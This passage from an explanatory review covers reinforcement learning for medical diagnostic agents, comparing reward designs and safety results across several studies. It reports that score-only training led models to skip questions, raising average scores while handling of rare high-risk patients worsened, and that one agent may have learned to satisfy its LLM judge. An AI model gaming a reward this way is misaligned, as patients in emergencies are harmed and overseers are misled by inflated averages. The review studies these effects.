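| Untrained | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Trained on the score only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
| With credit for questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |

The improvement on moderate-risk cases is the most convincing result, because the test set had 35 of them. The average scores of the two trained versions overlap across runs. The high-risk results come from only two of the 60 patients, so they show a possible failure but not how common it is. In one of the three runs without the credit, the model failed on the only high-risk case that the untrained model could solve, which didn't happen in any run with the credit.

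Even with the credit, the model asked only about half as many questions as the best strategy, which averaged 3.8. The version with separate updates for asking and deciding asked too many. At one point in training it solved both high-risk cases, but Murphy and Saenz had picked that point by looking at the test results. By the end of training, it asked five questions per case and its high-risk score was back to 0.158.

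The dosing task shows what happens when the credit is too large. There, a useful question reduces entropy by about 0.33, so the credit covers the price of 0.03 only if λ is around 0.1 or higher:

| λ | Average score | Questions per case | Cases with only one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | −0.022 | 2.8 | 74% |
| 0 | −0.012 | 1.4 | 91% |
| 0.03 | −0.010 | 1.2 | 93% |
| 0.1 | −0.036 | 2.7 | 62% |
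| 0.2 | −0.091 | 4.1 | 31% |

With λ = 0.2, the model asked more questions than the best strategy, which averaged 3.0, and its score fell. Murphy and Saenz consider 0.1 the best setting because the model's average number of questions was close to optimal. But at that setting it still stopped after one question in 62% of cases, so it must have asked far too many in some of the others. The researchers trained each version of the model only once.

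A more basic problem is that entropy measures what the model learns about the patient, whether or not that information affects the decision. Murphy and Saenz suggest instead rewarding questions for how much they improve the expected outcome.

### How the average can rise while rare cases suffer

The score alone encourages shortcuts. If a model mishandles both high-risk patients as in the abdominal-pain example, it loses 0.66 points on each, which lowers its average over 60 patients by 0.022. If it also skips one unnecessary question with each of the other 58, it gains back 0.029, so its average ends up 0.007 higher despite the errors in both emergencies.

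The model can't reserve its questions for emergencies, because the findings that would identify an emergency are hidden at the start. If it learns on common cases to stop after one question, it will probably do the same with a rare one. GRPO compares attempts at the same case, so training on emergencies can counteract this habit. But at the test set's rate, only about ten of the 300 training cases would be high-risk.

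The same effect appeared in refill triage, even though the model had already learned to ask questions carefully. Supervised fine-tuning on 800 example conversations raised its high-risk score from 0.151 to 0.195, but the extra questions lowered its average score from 0.386 to 0.318. Reinforcement learning on the score then cut the number of questions per case from 2.8 to 1.3 and raised the average to 0.431. The high-risk score fell to 0.032, well below the untrained model's 0.151. When credit for asking questions was added, the high-risk score was still only 0.043.

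A measure like Pass@k would not have shown this decline. For every high-risk refill patient, at least one of twelve attempts still came close to the best strategy's score, even though the typical attempt had become much worse.

### Actions missing from the supervised data

Reinforcement learning might seem a good way to fill gaps in the example conversations. Murphy and Saenz tested this by removing high-risk examples from the supervised data for acute diagnosis. When they removed all of them, the model never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reward. When they kept 30%, it chose emergency treatment in 21% of attempts. They then tried to repair this second model, testing it on 200 cases, 14 of them high-risk:

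| Model | Average score | High-risk score | High-risk cases solved | Low-risk cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.337 | −0.285 | 100% | 92% |
| Then RL with credit for questions | 0.236 | 0.092 | 14% | 45% |
| Then RL with separate updates | 0.292 | 0.040 | 36% | 16% |

Both methods made the typical high-risk result less bad, but the models lost most of their ability to find the best one, probably because they switched from a harmful action to a compromise such as admission. A model is much more likely to find a quick compromise by chance than a full series of questions followed by emergency treatment, so training reinforces the compromise more often. Adding the missing examples to the supervised data would fix this more directly.

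These results come from a 4-billion-parameter model and synthetic patients who always answer clearly. Larger models may give different results. *MedAction* (2026) trained diagnostic agents with up to 27 billion parameters and found that the benefit of reinforcement learning grew with model size.

### Estimating the value of a question

Most other medical dialogue agents train with a language model playing the patient, so developers can only estimate the value of each question.

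*ProMed* rewards a question according to how much the new facts it brings out matter to the case, using a language model to identify those facts. *PCQC* (2026) compares the evidence revealed by the model's question with the evidence that other questions it could have asked at the same point would have revealed. *MedAction* rewards a test only if the model's leading diagnosis doesn't move further from the correct one afterwards. With this reward, 4.6% of tests were followed by a worse leading diagnosis, compared with 15.2% when the model was rewarded for choosing the same tests as a reference list.

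Developers also limit questioning in different ways. *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter agent trained with a random limit on each conversation's length, so that it learned to work under varying time pressure.

Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMed-RL*, pay for evidence only when the diagnosis is right:

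reward = diagnosis score × (0.10 + 0.90 × √share of image reports obtained)

A correct diagnosis earns 0.10 when the model has none of the four reports, 0.55 when it has one and 1.00 when it has all four. A wrong diagnosis earns nothing, so the model gets no reward for ordering tests alone. But the reward doesn't penalise unnecessary tests, and a doctor who recognised the disease from the history would get only 0.10.

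On 2,500 rare-disease cases, this training raised the diagnostic accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 24.7% to 37.1%, compared with 54.2% for GPT-5. On a stricter measure, which counted a correct diagnosis only if the model had also obtained at least half of the test findings, its accuracy rose from 18.8% to 32.5%. Two senior physicians reviewed 200 of the trained model's correct cases and gave 83% of them at least 4 out of 5 for how well the evidence supported the diagnosis. They didn't review any of the model's cases from before reinforcement learning, so their ratings don't show that its reasoning improved.

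The training also had drawbacks. The model took 17.8 steps to examine and test each patient, up from 10.2, but the number of actions that revealed anything new rose by only 0.8 per case. It became worse at noticing when an image showed the wrong part of the body, catching 52.6% of such errors, down from 73.3%. As in refill triage, a higher average masked the fact that the model had become worse at a safety check it had already learned.

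### Training on whole consultations

The largest of these projects is Google DeepMind's *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), which trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 simulated patients, with conversations of up to 60 turns. In one case, a woman with swollen lips says she takes "a blood pressure pill". The pill is lisinopril, which caused the swelling, but she names it only if the agent asks.

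After each consultation, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores the transcript and the agent's notes. Management carries three ninths of the weight, diagnosis two ninths, and history-taking, communication, documentation and style one ninth each. A perfect consultation earns 3 points. The agent loses 3 points for giving contraindicated advice and 3 for missing a warning sign in the scenarios designed to test safety. A single dangerous error can therefore cancel all the points earned elsewhere, whereas the compromise in Murphy and Saenz's abdominal-pain case still earned a positive score.

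Questions carry no penalty until the conversation reaches 30 turns, and a growing penalty after that. Liévin and colleagues found that without this penalty, the agent listed every possible symptom instead of testing a hypothesis. Too much credit caused similar needless questioning in the dosing task.

On 200 safety scenarios, the results were better than before training but still poor in places:

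| Failure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a warning sign | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Contraindicated action | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Judged the case less urgent than it was | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Only the first two changes are clearly larger than chance would produce. The same kind of judge also provided the training reward, so the agent may partly have learned to satisfy it. Clinicians provided more independent evidence by comparing conversations without knowing which model had produced them. They preferred the trained agent in 87.6% of 97 cases and judged its information gathering more complete in 90.7%. On the outside benchmark AgentClinic, diagnostic accuracy rose by 4 to 7 points, but chance could explain the gains.

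Safety scenarios made up only about 2% of the training cases, yet the agent missed fewer warning signs after training. The heavy penalties, the much larger model or the more detailed reward may explain the difference from Murphy and Saenz's results. Liévin and colleagues don't report a version trained without the penalties, which would help show whether the penalties made the difference.
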